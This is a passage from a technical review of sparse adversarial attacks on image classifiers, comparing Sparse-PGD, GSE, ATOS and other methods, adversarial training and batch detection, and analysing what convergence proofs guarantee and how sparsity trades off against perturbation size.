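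In a row of five pixels, a patch two pixels wide has four possible positions. Placing patches at the first three covers the pixels (1, 2, 2, 1, 0) times, and clipping these counts at 1 gives the mask (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Sparse-PGD counts three patches, but two would cover the same pixels, so the true group count is 2. Finding the smallest number of patches that covers a mask is a set-cover problem, which is hard in general. The attack's count is never lower than the true count, so the attack may use fewer groups than the budget allows but never more. In Zhong and Liu's simulations with fewer than five 3 × 3 patches, the true count was on average more than 95% of the attack's count.

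GSE and ATOS report the number of touched windows, which would be 4 in this example. Sparse-PGD's count, unlike that number, does not depend on how close together the patches are. GSE and ATOS also let a region take any shape, whereas Sparse-PGD needs the shape in advance.

To update a position's score, the attack adds up the mask gradients of all the pixels under the patch. The patch can be a row, a column, a star or a letter. An attacker can also cap how much any pixel changes, which makes the patch a faint watermark. A 208-pixel circle cut the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet-100 network from 83.0% to 44.2% with a cap of 8/255, and to 8.8% with a cap of 64/255. A 1,747-pixel letter "A" cut it to 2.0% with the 8/255 cap.

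The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under patch attacks. LOAP is an earlier gradient-based attack that also optimises the patch's position. The Sparse-PGD column shows the projected version, which was the stronger one throughout.

| Network trained on | Patches | Sparse-RS | LOAP | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | two 3 × 3 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
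| Ordinary images | one 5 × 5 | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Scattered pixels | two 3 × 3 | 65.5% | 60.0% | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Scattered pixels | one 5 × 5 | 56.4% | 35.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| The same patches | two 3 × 3 | 77.5% | 81.4% | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| The same patches | one 5 × 5 | 72.9% | 73.1% | 56.0% | 55.9% |

Here Sparse-PGD is clearly the strongest single attack. The random search adds almost nothing, even on the adversarially trained networks.

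### The patch results undercut the pixel results

Two 3 × 3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so every such attack also fits within a budget of 20 scattered pixels. The network trained on scattered pixels keeps 46.7% accuracy under the patch attack, so its accuracy under the best possible 20-pixel attack is at most that. But its measured accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack is 61.7%, so this pixel attack must have missed successful perturbations for at least 15% of the test images.

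The gap is far larger on ImageNet-100. Sparse-AutoAttack left the network trained on scattered pixels at 61.2% accuracy when it changed 200 scattered pixels, but at 10.0% when it used two 10 × 10 patches, which change at most 200 pixels.

The search over scattered pixels may be too weak on adversarially trained networks. This is a likelier explanation for the weak results against patches than Zhong and Liu's, which is that adversarial training does not carry over to unseen kinds of perturbation, because these patches are within the budget that the network was supposed to withstand.

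The step sizes may be part of the problem. For patches, Zhong and Liu use steps 20 times smaller than for scattered pixels and wait 50 iterations before drawing new scores. They also used one 5 × 5 patch to attack the network trained on scattered pixels. Its accuracy rose from 26.7% to 58.1% when they raised the step size α from 0.0125 to 0.25, the value they use for scattered pixels. They had checked the settings for scattered pixels on a different network, where the step size hardly mattered.

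### Training against sparse attacks

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images and then updates the network on the attacked images. sAT, the simplest version using Sparse-PGD, reached 36.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20-pixel attacks. The 61.7% comes from sTRADES, which uses the TRADES loss. This loss rewards correct predictions on clean images and similar predictions for the clean and attacked versions of each image.

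Both run only 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD per batch. Two other choices made a large difference to sTRADES:

| Training choice | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Budget of 20 pixels in training, as in the test | 34.0% |
| Budget of 80 pixels | 54.5% |
| Budget of 120 pixels | 61.7% |
| Budget of 200 pixels | 55.5% |
| 120 pixels, projected version only | 41.5% |
| 120 pixels, unprojected version only | 39.4% |

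Reaching 61.7% required both training with a budget six times larger than the one used in the test and choosing randomly between the two versions of Sparse-PGD for each batch.

Training is slow. On one graphics card, sTRADES took five and a half hours for CIFAR-10, and sAT took 325 hours for ImageNet-100. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried to speed it up by cutting the attack to a single iteration. With sAT, this reduced robust accuracy from 36.2% to zero. The network labelled 90.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack, compared with 77.5% of clean images, but it had learned to resist only that attack.

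The one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels. Zhong and colleagues scaled its perturbations down to various fractions, and accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so the size of the changes was not the cause. They also found that the training loss is unusually jagged, because a tiny change to the network can alter which pixels the best attack uses and make the training gradient jump.

The remedy is to make the loss smoother by combining TRADES with soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes, and with random noise added to the training images. This raised the robust accuracy of one-step training to 63.0%, with a training time of 50 minutes. Training with 20 iterations and the same additions reached 65.5% in 5 hours and 22 minutes. Soft labels seem to matter most, since mixing the clean and attacked losses without them gave only 2.6%.

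On the fast-trained network, Sparse-PGD alone lowered accuracy to 67.2%, close to Sparse-RS's 65.4%, so gradient masking appears much weaker there. Zhong and colleagues left patches to future work, so it is unknown whether the 63.0% would hold against two small patches.

### Detecting a batch of attacks

A defender can also try to detect the attack. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of images together instead of judging each one separately. It compares the values in the network's second-to-last layer for the batch with those for a set of clean images, measuring both how widely the values spread across the images and how they vary when random noise is added to each image. It raises an alarm if the combined difference is larger than in 95% of random regroupings of the same images, which keeps false alarms on clean batches to about 5%.

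On CIFAR-10, USAD detected Sparse-PGD at budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. USAD's detection rate was 100% in nearly all the sparse settings, and Zhou and colleagues mention only a slight shortfall on a weak ℓ1 attack. Each batch contained 50 successful adversarial images.

An attacker who hides a few attacked images among many clean ones would be harder to detect. In a test with faint changes to every pixel, the detection rate fell to 90% when 60% of the batch was clean and to 35% when 80% was clean. When the attacker knew the detector and optimised against it, again with faint changes, USAD still detected 82% of batches of ten images and nearly all batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues warn that a harmless shift in the incoming images can trigger a false detection.

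## What the convergence proofs guarantee

Zhu and colleagues claim convergence for the homotopy attack, Sadiku and colleagues for the second phase of GSE, and Heshmati and colleagues for ATOS. At best, such a proof shows that the perturbation converges to a critical point. It doesn't show that the model makes a mistake on the perturbed input, or that the perturbation is the sparsest possible.

### The standard theorem

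Attouch, Bolte and Svaiter (2010), in *Convergence of descent methods for semi-algebraic and tame problems*, give the theorem that most proofs in this area build on. Let F be the whole objective, such as the loss plus λ times the penalty. The theorem has four main conditions:

1. **Sufficient decrease.** Each step lowers F by at least a times the squared length of the step, for some fixed a above zero.
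2. **Subgradient bound.** After each step, F has a subgradient no longer than b times the step, for some fixed b. A subgradient is a generalised slope that can exist even at kinks and jumps.
3. **Boundedness.** The perturbations stay within a finite region.
4. **The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz (KL) property.** Near a critical point, one can rescale the values of F so that its slope no longer fades to zero.

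A further continuity condition holds automatically for proximal gradient steps. Under these conditions, the perturbations converge to a single critical point.

Sufficient decrease makes the steps shrink to zero, because F can't decrease without limit. The subgradient then shrinks to zero too, so if the perturbation converges, it converges to a critical point. But shrinking steps don't guarantee that it converges. For example, if the steps have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the sum of their squares is finite, about 1.64, but the path is infinitely long. The perturbation could then circle forever, and Attouch and colleagues cite a smooth function of two variables on which a gradient path does this. The KL property rules this out by making the total length of the path finite.

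The function x² has the KL property. Its slope, 2x, shrinks to zero near the minimum, but its square root, |x|, has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at the minimum. A function is semi-algebraic if its graph can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and every such function has the KL property. The count, the half-quasinorm penalty and the scores of a ReLU network are all semi-algebraic. Cross-entropy adds exponentials and logarithms, but it belongs to a wider class of "tame" functions that also have the property. The KL property is therefore rarely the obstacle for these attacks, and the limits on pixel values ensure boundedness.

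The other two conditions depend on how fast the gradient of the loss can change. Let K be its maximum change per unit of distance. For a proximal gradient step with a step size α below 1/K, the conditions hold with a = (1/α − K)/2 and b = 1/α + K. With K = 10 and α = 0.05, a is 5 and b is 30. A step of length 0.1 then lowers F by at least 0.05, and after a step of length 0.001 the subgradient is at most 0.03. If no such K exists, neither condition is guaranteed.

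### The unchanged image as a critical point

Being a critical point is a weak property when the penalty is the number of changed elements. Kanzow and Weiß (2025), in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, state that a subgradient of this penalty is zero at every changed element and can take any value at an unchanged one. A perturbation is therefore critical if the gradient of the loss is zero at the changed elements, however large it is at the others. An attacker could pick any set of elements in a CIFAR-10 image and minimise the loss over those alone, and the result would be a critical point and even a local minimum. There are 2³⁰⁷² such sets, including the empty set, so leaving the image unchanged is also a local minimum.

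The half-quasinorm penalty also makes the unchanged image a local minimum. Let G be the steepest slope of the loss for any one element. Changing an element by t lowers the loss by at most Gt and adds λ√t to the penalty. The penalty wins if λ√t is greater than Gt, which means

t < (λ/G)²

With λ = 0.1 and G = 2, the penalty outweighs any reduction in the loss for all changes below 0.0025, or about two thirds of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The same holds when many elements change at once, because the comparisons for the separate elements can be added up. An algorithm can therefore meet every condition of the theorem and converge without producing an attack.

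An algorithm moves away from the unchanged image only if its steps are long enough for the proximal operator to jump over the range in which the penalty outweighs the reduction in loss. The table shows the required step size for λ = 0.1, assuming that the loss has a slope of 2 with respect to one element at the unchanged image and that the changes are not capped.

| Penalty | Penalty always wins for changes below | Step size needed to leave zero |
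|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | no such range | any |
| Half-quasinorm penalty | 0.0025 | above 0.0042 |
| Count | 0.05 | above 0.05 |

With the half-quasinorm penalty and a step size just above 0.0042, the gradient step gives a change of 0.0084 before thresholding. Half thresholding reduces this to two thirds of its size, 0.0056, which is above the range where a change of zero is always better.

The theorem, however, requires a step size below 1/K. If K is 500, it would guarantee convergence only for step sizes below 0.002, at which half thresholding always returns zero and the attack does nothing.

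Longer steps also rule out more of the poor critical points. If repeated hard thresholding converges to a perturbation, no unchanged element can have a slope steeper than √(2λ/α). For λ = 0.1, this limit falls from 2 at α = 0.05 to 1 at α = 0.2. An attacker who can't lengthen the steps can lower λ instead. Both the homotopy attack and GSE begin by searching for a λ at which the first step changes at least one element.

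The smooth counts in σ-zero and ATOS have zero gradient at zero, so the unchanged image is a critical point only if the loss also has zero gradient there. But a critical point can still be so close to the unchanged image that the final rounding removes the change, as in the earlier ATOS example, where the loss and the penalty balanced at a change of 0.0014.

### The homotopy attack's borrowed theorem

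Zhu and colleagues take their guarantee from Li and Lin, whose theorem requires the gradient of the loss to change at a bounded rate. A ReLU network doesn't meet this requirement, because the gradient can jump by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily small distance where a unit switches on. The untargeted version treats negative margins as zero, which adds another jump in the gradient exactly where the model starts to make a mistake.

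A kink in the loss can stop even gradient descent from converging. Suppose the loss is |δ|, the step size is 0.1 and the first perturbation is 0.05. The slope there is 1, so gradient descent moves to −0.05, where the slope is −1 and the next step returns to 0.05. The perturbation alternates between these two values forever, and the loss never falls. The line search in Li and Lin's method would shorten the steps, but the theorem no longer guarantees where they lead.

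The later papers *Convergence analysis of nonmonotone proximal gradient methods under local Lipschitz continuity* (2024) and *Convergence of Nonmonotone Proximal Gradient Methods under the Kurdyka-Lojasiewicz Property* (2024) weaken the condition by letting K differ from region to region. This does not solve the problem, because no finite K works in any region around a kink, however small. The condition is more plausible for networks with smooth activation functions, including standard vision transformers, although K could be very large for them.

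Even for a smooth network, Li and Lin prove only that the accumulation points of the non-monotone method used in the homotopy attack are critical points. An accumulation point is one that the run keeps returning to, arbitrarily closely. This result doesn't guarantee convergence to a single point, since a run that alternated between two perturbations would have two accumulation points.

The theorem also does not cover the controls that Zhu and colleagues added. Suppose the penalty is λ = 0.2 per changed element, and the loss is 1 for the unchanged image, 0.95 if either of two elements changes and 0.4 if both do. Changing both lowers the objective from 1 to 0.8. If the limit on new elements allows only one of them to change, the objective rises to 1.15, so sufficient decrease fails. The push on existing changes leaves out the count penalty, and the attack stops at its first success, whether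 or not that point is critical.

These controls nevertheless account for much of the attack's performance. Without them, the attack is closer to what Li and Lin analysed, but it changed more than five times as many elements on ImageNet.

### What GSE's proof covers

Sadiku and colleagues prove that phase two of GSE, which sets every element outside the chosen region back to zero after each step, is equivalent to ordinary accelerated gradient descent on the chosen elements alone. Suppose the attack may change only the first and third of three elements. If the accelerated step gives (0.2, 0.1, −0.3), setting the second element back to zero gives (0.2, 0, −0.3). Accelerated gradient descent on just the first and third elements would also give 0.2 and −0.3.

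The proof is correct, but it establishes only the guarantees that the ordinary algorithm already has. Nesterov's rate of 1/k² holds for convex functions. If the objective were convex and smooth enough for GSE's CIFAR-10 step size of 0.005, and its minimum were 0.8 from the starting point, 170 accelerated steps would be guaranteed to bring the objective within 0.009 of its lowest value, compared with 0.38 for plain gradient descent. Neither bound applies when the objective includes a neural network.

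Li and Lin wrote in 2015 that nobody knew whether the usual accelerated method always reaches a critical point on non-convex problems, so they added the monitor step. *Accelerated Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Nonlinear and Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) proves convergence for smooth non-convex functions, but with its own step-size rule. GSE uses Nesterov's original schedule and has no monitor.

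Phase one has no comparable guarantee, because the weights λ change after every iteration. A step may lower the objective under the old weights but raise it under the new ones. For example, if a step shrinks some changes inside a large region, it might lower the penalty by 0.3 and raise the loss by 0.2, so the objective falls by 0.1. If λ then halves for those elements, the same step lowers the penalty by only 0.15 under the new weights, so the objective rises by 0.05. No single F must keep falling, so even the first condition of the standard theorem has no clear meaning here.

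### The missing bound in ATOS

Heshmati and colleagues bound how fast the gradient of their penalty can change. For the pixel attack, the bound is 1.74/σ². The objective multiplies the penalty by σ², so if the penalty's weight λ_s is 1, it contributes at most 1.74 to K in every stage.

They give no such bound for the loss, which could affect the safe step size far more. If the gradient of the cross-entropy can change by up to 1,000 per unit of distance, and the loss has its starting weight of 0.0125, then the loss adds 12.5 to K and the safe step size falls from 0.57 to 0.07. For a ReLU network, such as the ResNet152 in their tests, no such bound exists.

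The printed convergence theorem for ATOS lists only conditions (i), the KL property, and (iv), the existence of a limit point. Conditions (ii) and (iii) seem to be missing, and are probably sufficient decrease and the subgradient bound. The proof contains only a remark that these can be verified in the same way as for the gradual sparse attack. The theorem also assumes a fixed objective, but ATOS changes σ every 200 iterations, so the theorem applies at most to the last stage, if that stage ran forever.

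The final rounding then moves each element by up to half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The rounded perturbation is generally no longer a critical point, and the model may classify the perturbed image correctly, so ATOS sometimes has to restart.

σ-zero and Sparse-PGD fit the standard theorem even less well, because σ-zero's normalised steps and Sparse-PGD's sign-based steps don't shrink just because the gradient does. Both attacks still beat most of their rivals in the tests described above, so a convergence proof is a poor guide to which attack works best.

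### How many steps a guarantee can require

The standard theorem sets no limit on the number of steps. For a smooth loss without a penalty, there is a simple bound. If the loss can fall by at most D, then N steps of gradient descent with a step size of 1/K reach at least one point where the gradient has a length of at most

√(2KD/N)

With K = 100, D = 5 and GSE's 200 iterations, the bound is 2.2, which could still be a steep slope. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 100,000 iterations.

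Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points* that this rate is the best possible in general. If a method uses only gradients and function values, and only K and D are known about the loss, then halving the target gradient length can require four times as many steps. For deterministic methods, the factor is still at least about 3.3 if the second derivatives also change at a bounded rate, and at least about 3 even for arbitrarily smooth functions. Acceleration can't improve on the factor of four when only the gradient's rate of change is known, and Ghadimi and Lan's accelerated method has the same order of guarantee as gradient descent.

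These lower bounds come from specially constructed functions with many variables, so attacking a trained classifier may be much easier. They also apply to finding a critical point, which an attack doesn't need to do. σ-zero fooled a robust CIFAR-10 network on every image in 100 iterations.

The KL property can give faster rates close to a critical point. Li and Lin prove such rates for the monotone version of their method, and the rate depends on how much rescaling the objective needs. For an objective shaped like x² near its minimum, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, while for x⁴ the bound on the error after k steps is of order 1/k². Nobody knows what shape the objective of a typical attack has, and the rates apply only after an unknown number of steps. They also don't cover the non-monotone version used in the homotopy attack.

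### An attack built from the theory

Kanzow and Weiß started from an exact reformulation of the count and then tried the resulting algorithm on a neural network. They give each element of the perturbation a companion variable yᵢ, which can't be negative, and require δᵢyᵢ = 0. A changed element must therefore have yᵢ = 0. One version of the method then replaces the count penalty with

λ·Σ yᵢ(yᵢ − 2)

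Each term is zero at yᵢ = 0 and lowest at yᵢ = 1, where it equals −λ. Only unchanged elements can lower the sum, each by up to λ. If one of three elements changes, say the first, the sum is lowest at y = (0, 1, 1), where it equals −2λ. Adding the constant 3λ gives λ, which is the count penalty for one change. Kanzow and Weiß prove that the original and reformulated problems have the same global minima and the same local minima.

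The requirement δᵢyᵢ = 0 is awkward for an algorithm, so they replace it with a charge of β·Σ|δᵢ|yᵢ. Choosing the best yᵢ for a given change then leaves a penalty of

β|δᵢ| − β²δᵢ²/(4λ)

up to |δᵢ| = 2λ/β, and a constant λ beyond that. This is the minimax concave penalty from the discussion of StrAttack. With λ = 0.1, it becomes flat at a change of 0.2 if β = 1, and at 0.02 if β = 10.

Kanzow and Weiß call the penalty exact because a finite β is enough, under suitable conditions on the constraints. Once β is large enough, all the non-zero changes at a local minimum of the original problem lie on the flat part of the penalty, where each adds exactly λ. The slope at zero, which is β, is then steep enough to keep the other changes at zero. Kanzow and Weiß also prove a version of this for critical points, which matters more in practice because algorithms find critical points.

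An exact reformulation keeps the original problem's local minima, including bad ones such as the unchanged image. However, the algorithm starts with a low β, which holds elements at zero only weakly.

The test used the first 100 training images of MNIST and a network with 99.2% test accuracy. Its sigmoid activations and average pooling make it smooth, unlike the ReLU networks in most attack papers. Kanzow and Weiß increased the weight on the loss until each attack worked, and compared two solvers for their penalty with a plain proximal gradient method for the count:

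| Method | Average changed pixels |
|---|---|
| Exact penalty, spectral gradient solver | about 11 |
| Proximal gradient method for the count | about 17 |
| Exact penalty, proximal solver | about 29 |

The spectral gradient solver sets its step size from recent changes in the gradient and allows the objective to rise temporarily. It gave the sparsest attacks, but the plain proximal method was much faster.

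It is hard to tell from these results how the method would compare with σ-zero or PDPGD, because Kanzow and Weiß didn't test it against other published attacks and used an unusual loss. The loss, which they describe as a heuristic, rewards raising the probabilities of all nine wrong digits together, although an untargeted attack needs only one of them to exceed the probability of the correct digit.

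The gap between the two solvers is more informative, because the exactness results apply equally to both. The proximal solver changed more than twice as many pixels as the spectral gradient solver. But it did better in another experiment, on learning sparse representations of data, where it found the best objective value in about 90 of 100 test problems and the spectral gradient solver did so in about 10.

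## Fewer pixels or smaller changes

An attack that changes fewer elements generally has to change each of them more. A low number of changed elements can therefore mean that the attack chooses elements well, or only that it makes larger changes than other attacks. A linear approximation of the network helps to distinguish these two explanations.

### The trade-off in a linear model

Suppose the model's margin is m, and changing element i by one unit in the direction that helps the attack lowers the margin by gᵢ. If each element i changes by δᵢ in that direction, the attack works once the sum of gᵢ|δᵢ| reaches m.

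If no element may change by more than ε, element i can contribute at most εgᵢ. To change as few elements as possible, the attacker takes the steepest ones first and stops at the smallest k for which

ε·(sum of the k largest slopes) ≥ m

Suppose the slopes are (4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1) and m = 2. With a cap of 0.5, changing one element is enough, because 0.5 × 4 = 2. With a cap of 0.25, the attack must change three elements, because the two steepest contribute only 1.75. With a cap of 0.2, it must change four, because the three steepest contribute only 1.8.

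Without a cap, the smallest Euclidean size that k elements can achieve is

m / √(sum of the k largest squared slopes)

This bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the attacker reaches it by making each change proportional to its slope. The table gives the smallest possible value of each measure for the example.

| Elements changed | Smallest Euclidean size | Smallest peak change |
|---|---|---|
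| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0.371 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.359 | 0.182 |
| 6 | 0.354 | 0.167 |

Going from six elements to one triples the peak change but raises the Euclidean size by only 41%. Most of that increase comes from dropping from two elements to one. The two columns describe different perturbations. The six-element perturbation with the smallest Euclidean size has a peak of 0.25, and the one with the smallest peak has a Euclidean size of 0.408.

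Changing more elements shrinks the perturbation most when all the slopes are equal, because the extra elements are never steeper than the ones already in use. With equal slopes, changing 100 times as many elements divides the Euclidean size by 10 and the peak by 100.

### What the pixel range and curvature change

Because pixel values are limited, the attacker should rank elements by slope times how far each can move, rather than by slope alone. If the element with slope 4 can move by only 0.1 before it reaches white, it contributes at most 0.4. A one-element attack must then change the element with slope 3 by 0.67. With a cap of 0.25, the attack needs five elements instead of three.

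Curvature matters most for the sparsest attacks, because they make larger changes, whose effects are harder to predict from the gradient. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, the true margin can differ from the linear prediction by up to (K/2)‖δ‖². With K = 4, this bound is 0.5 for the one-element attack and 0.25 for the six-element attack of smallest Euclidean size. Changing a single element may therefore not be enough.

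### What limiting the peak costs ATOS

Heshmati and colleagues ran the pixel version of ATOS with and without controlling the peak change. Their targeted attacks again aimed for the model's least likely label.

| Network and task | Pixels, no peak control | Pixels, peak control | Mean peak with control | Increase in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, untargeted | 6 | 48 | 0.032 | 8.0 times |
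| CIFAR-10 network, targeted | 16 | 114 | 0.049 | 7.1 times |
| ResNet152, untargeted | 98 | 739 | 0.019 | 7.5 times |
| ResNet152, targeted | 396 | 1,896 | 0.042 | 4.8 times |
| Vision transformer, untargeted | 211 | 459 | 0.021 | 2.2 times |
| Vision transformer, targeted | 501 | 1,373 | 0.040 | 2.7 times |

Keeping the changes faint means changing many more pixels, though on the ResNet152 the 739 pixels are still a small part of the image. The increase looks smaller on the vision transformer partly because ATOS already did poorly there without peak control, changing more pixels than both rivals in the untargeted test. Heshmati and colleagues also used different step sizes and schedules for the two versions, so peak control may not account for the whole increase.

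The ranking of attacks depends on the peak too. In untargeted attacks on the ResNet152 without peak control, ATOS changed a fifth as many pixels as the gradual sparse attack. At a mean peak of about 0.02, it changed only 13% fewer (739 against 851). In the targeted test with peak control, the gradual sparse attack changed fewer pixels than ATOS (1,709 against 1,896), although it failed on 0.1% of the images.

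### GSE, SAPF and the homotopy attack

In the comparison by Sadiku and colleagues on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the untargeted attacks appear to trade fewer changed pixels for a larger overall change. GSE changed 42.5 pixels, and its total change had a Euclidean size of 0.76. The homotopy attack changed 55.3 pixels with a size of 0.64, and SAPF changed 87.3 pixels with a size of 0.41.

The linear trade-off alone cannot explain the gap between GSE and SAPF. SAPF changed 2.05 times as many pixels, which can divide the smallest possible Euclidean size by at most √2.05, or 1.43. If GSE's perturbations had been as small as possible for their number of pixels, SAPF's size could not have been below about 0.53. Curvature might explain part of the difference, but the targeted results suggest that GSE itself is a cause. In those results, the two attacks changed almost the same number of pixels, but GSE's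 Euclidean size was 1.13 and SAPF's was 0.78. GSE keeps its changes next to each other, so it has to pass over steep elements elsewhere in the image and make larger changes to the elements it uses.

The homotopy attack's average change is nearly as large as its cap allows. This average is the ℓ1 norm divided by the number of changed elements. The table gives it for the targeted attacks of Zhu and colleagues, where the cap or average peak was about 0.05.

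| Attack | Average change, CIFAR-10 | Average change, ImageNet | Euclidean size, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homotopy attack | 0.048 | 0.041 | 2.13 |
| GreedyFool | 0.035 | 0.027 | 3.18 |
| StrAttack | 0.015 | 0.0025 | 1.14 |
| SAPF | 0.014 | 0.0021 | 0.98 |

On ImageNet, the homotopy attack and SAPF have almost the same ℓ1 norm, 112 and 117. The homotopy attack changes a twentieth as many elements, and its ℓ2 norm is about twice as large. GreedyFool's average change per altered element is smaller than the homotopy attack's, but it alters so many more elements that its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are both larger. The largest change to any element is the same on average for GreedyFool and the homotopy attack.

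SAPF's average change on ImageNet is about half a step on the 0-to-255 scale, and StrAttack's is slightly larger. An ordinary image file stores whole-number colour values, so saving the images would erase many of the more than 54,000 element changes counted for each attack.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the high ratio for their attack may be evidence against replacing the count of changed elements with the ℓ1 norm. The linear model doesn't support this. When the change to each element is capped, the attack with the smallest ℓ1 norm also changes the elements with the steepest gradients first, each up to the cap, so it changes the same elements as the attack with the lowest count. None of the three rival attacks minimises the ℓ1 norm, so their ratios provide little evidence about it.

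### Ways to keep the changes small

A hard cap, as in the homotopy attack, gives every image the same limit and makes counts easy to compare, but it allows as much change in a clear sky as in a patch of fur. Croce and Hein set a separate limit for each colour value. They calculate the standard deviation of that colour across the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, do the same with its two vertical neighbours, and multiply the square root of the smaller result by a scaling factor. If the standard deviations at a grey pixel are 0.25 and 0.09, the square root of the smaller is 0.3, and a scaling factor of 0.5 lets the pixel change by up to 0.15. A pixel in a uniform area, or on an edge that runs exactly along a row or column, may not change at all. These limits make attacks harder, and success rates on ordinary models were only 50% to 70%.

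A Euclidean penalty doesn't strictly limit how much any one element can change. In the linear model, it makes each element's change proportional to its slope, so a few elements with steep slopes can change a lot while many others change slightly.

The smooth peak penalty in ATOS lets the peak vary from image to image. In untargeted attacks on ResNet152, the peak had a mean of 0.019 and a standard deviation of 0.009, while the standard deviation was 0.001 or less for two rival attacks with hard caps. An image that is easy to attack can receive fainter changes than it would under a common cap. The drawback is that two attacks with the same mean peak may have very different peaks on the same image.

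GSE fixes the positions first and then reduces the Euclidean size. How much the second phase helps depends on which positions the first phase chose. In the linear example with a cap of 0.25, filling the steepest elements in order gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.125), with Euclidean size 0.375. Optimising the same three elements for Euclidean size lowers it only to 0.371 and raises the largest change to 0.276. If the first phase had chosen the three elements with slope 1, the best possible size would be 1.15. The homotopy attack also has a step that works on fixed positions, but uses it mainly to increase changes towards the cap.

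### Do ℓ1 attacks need concentrated changes?

An ℓ1 limit restricts the total change but not how the attack distributes it. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept this limit fixed and lowered the maximum change to each element from 1 to 2/255 in steps. They tested all 18 combinations of three ℓ1 attacks and six ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

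The capped attacks enforce all the limits in one projection, which soft-thresholds the proposed changes, clips them to the cap and the pixel range, and raises the threshold until the total is within its limit. Suppose the proposed changes are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), the cap is 0.25 and the total may be at most 0.5. A threshold of 0.075 gives (0.25, 0.225, 0.025), which adds up to exactly 0.5.

In all 18 combinations, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. At the tightest such cap, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate, while its peak change fell by 80% and its effective support nearly tripled. Effective support estimates how many elements account for most of the change. It is the perturbation's squared ℓ1 norm divided by its squared Euclidean norm. For the perturbations in the first section's table, it is 1.9 for (0.64, −0.36, 0, 0) and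 4 for (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

Smaller totals do not explain the difference. Shirian and colleagues reran the ℓ1-APGD attack without a cap, giving it the same total on each image as its successful capped version had used. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median peak was 0.457 and the effective support was 215 without the cap, compared with 0.016 and 1,770 with it.

Attacks succeed far less often when the cap is applied only by clipping the finished perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 92% of images when it respected the cap throughout and on 47% when Shirian and colleagues clipped its output. For the ℓ1 version of FMN, the success rates were 92% and 4%. This is because the attack can't compensate elsewhere for what clipping removes. In the linear example, a single change of 0.5 clipped to 0.25 closes only half the margin.

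Despite these results, spreading the change can weaken an attack. In the linear example, an ℓ1 budget of 0.5 lowers the margin by 2 without a cap, by 1.75 with a cap of 0.25 and by 1.25 with a cap of 0.125. An attack with a larger budget than it needs can lower the margin by less without failing more often, and in 15 of the 18 combinations the uncapped attack already fooled the model on at least 86% of images.

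Some baselines were also weak. On an ImageNet vision transformer, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some successful attacks.

On two classifiers adversarially trained against small peak changes, ℓ1-APGD lost more than 5% of its successes under every cap tested, plausibly because these models had learned to resist the small changes that a cap enforces. But another attack, SLIDE, kept at least 95% of its successes on the same two models with caps of 64/255 and 4/255, so the need for large changes partly depends on the attack.

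### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

Lowering p towards 1 also concentrates the changes on fewer elements. In the linear model, the best attack for a given ℓp norm with p above 1 makes each change proportional to the slope raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For the slopes (4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1), the changes are in the ratio 4:3:2:1:1:1 at p = 2 and 16:9:4:1:1:1 at p = 1.5. At p = 1.1, the change to the second element is 6% of the change to the first, and the others are negligible.

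In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine network architectures and four data sets. For each p, they set the size limit so that the attack cut accuracy to a third of its normal level, which makes the perturbations comparable in strength. They scored sparsity with two measures that give little weight to tiny changes. They scored smoothness by how much a perturbation changes when blurred, how much it changes when its fine detail is removed, and how well each pixel can be predicted from its neighbours.

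Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4, while sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The value of p that best balanced the two was usually between 1.3 and 1.5. It was close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and tended to be higher and vary more for transformers. Sparsity also peaked at around p = 1.3, whereas the linear model would predict a steady decline from p = 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to the different algorithm they used at p = 1.

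The paper's "best" p is the one that maximises the lowest of its five measures, after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A different set of measures could give a different p. No person rated the images.

### Whether people notice

Researchers often treat a small peak change as proof that nobody would see the attack. Heshmati and colleagues call almost all perturbations from their peak-controlled group attack imperceptible because the mean peaks are below 0.03 (about 8 steps out of 255) in untargeted attacks and below 0.07 (about 18 steps) in targeted ones. But the survey instructions in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) use a change of 8 steps as the example of a highly perturbed image. That example came from an attack on the whole image, so it doesn't show how visible changes to a few regions are.

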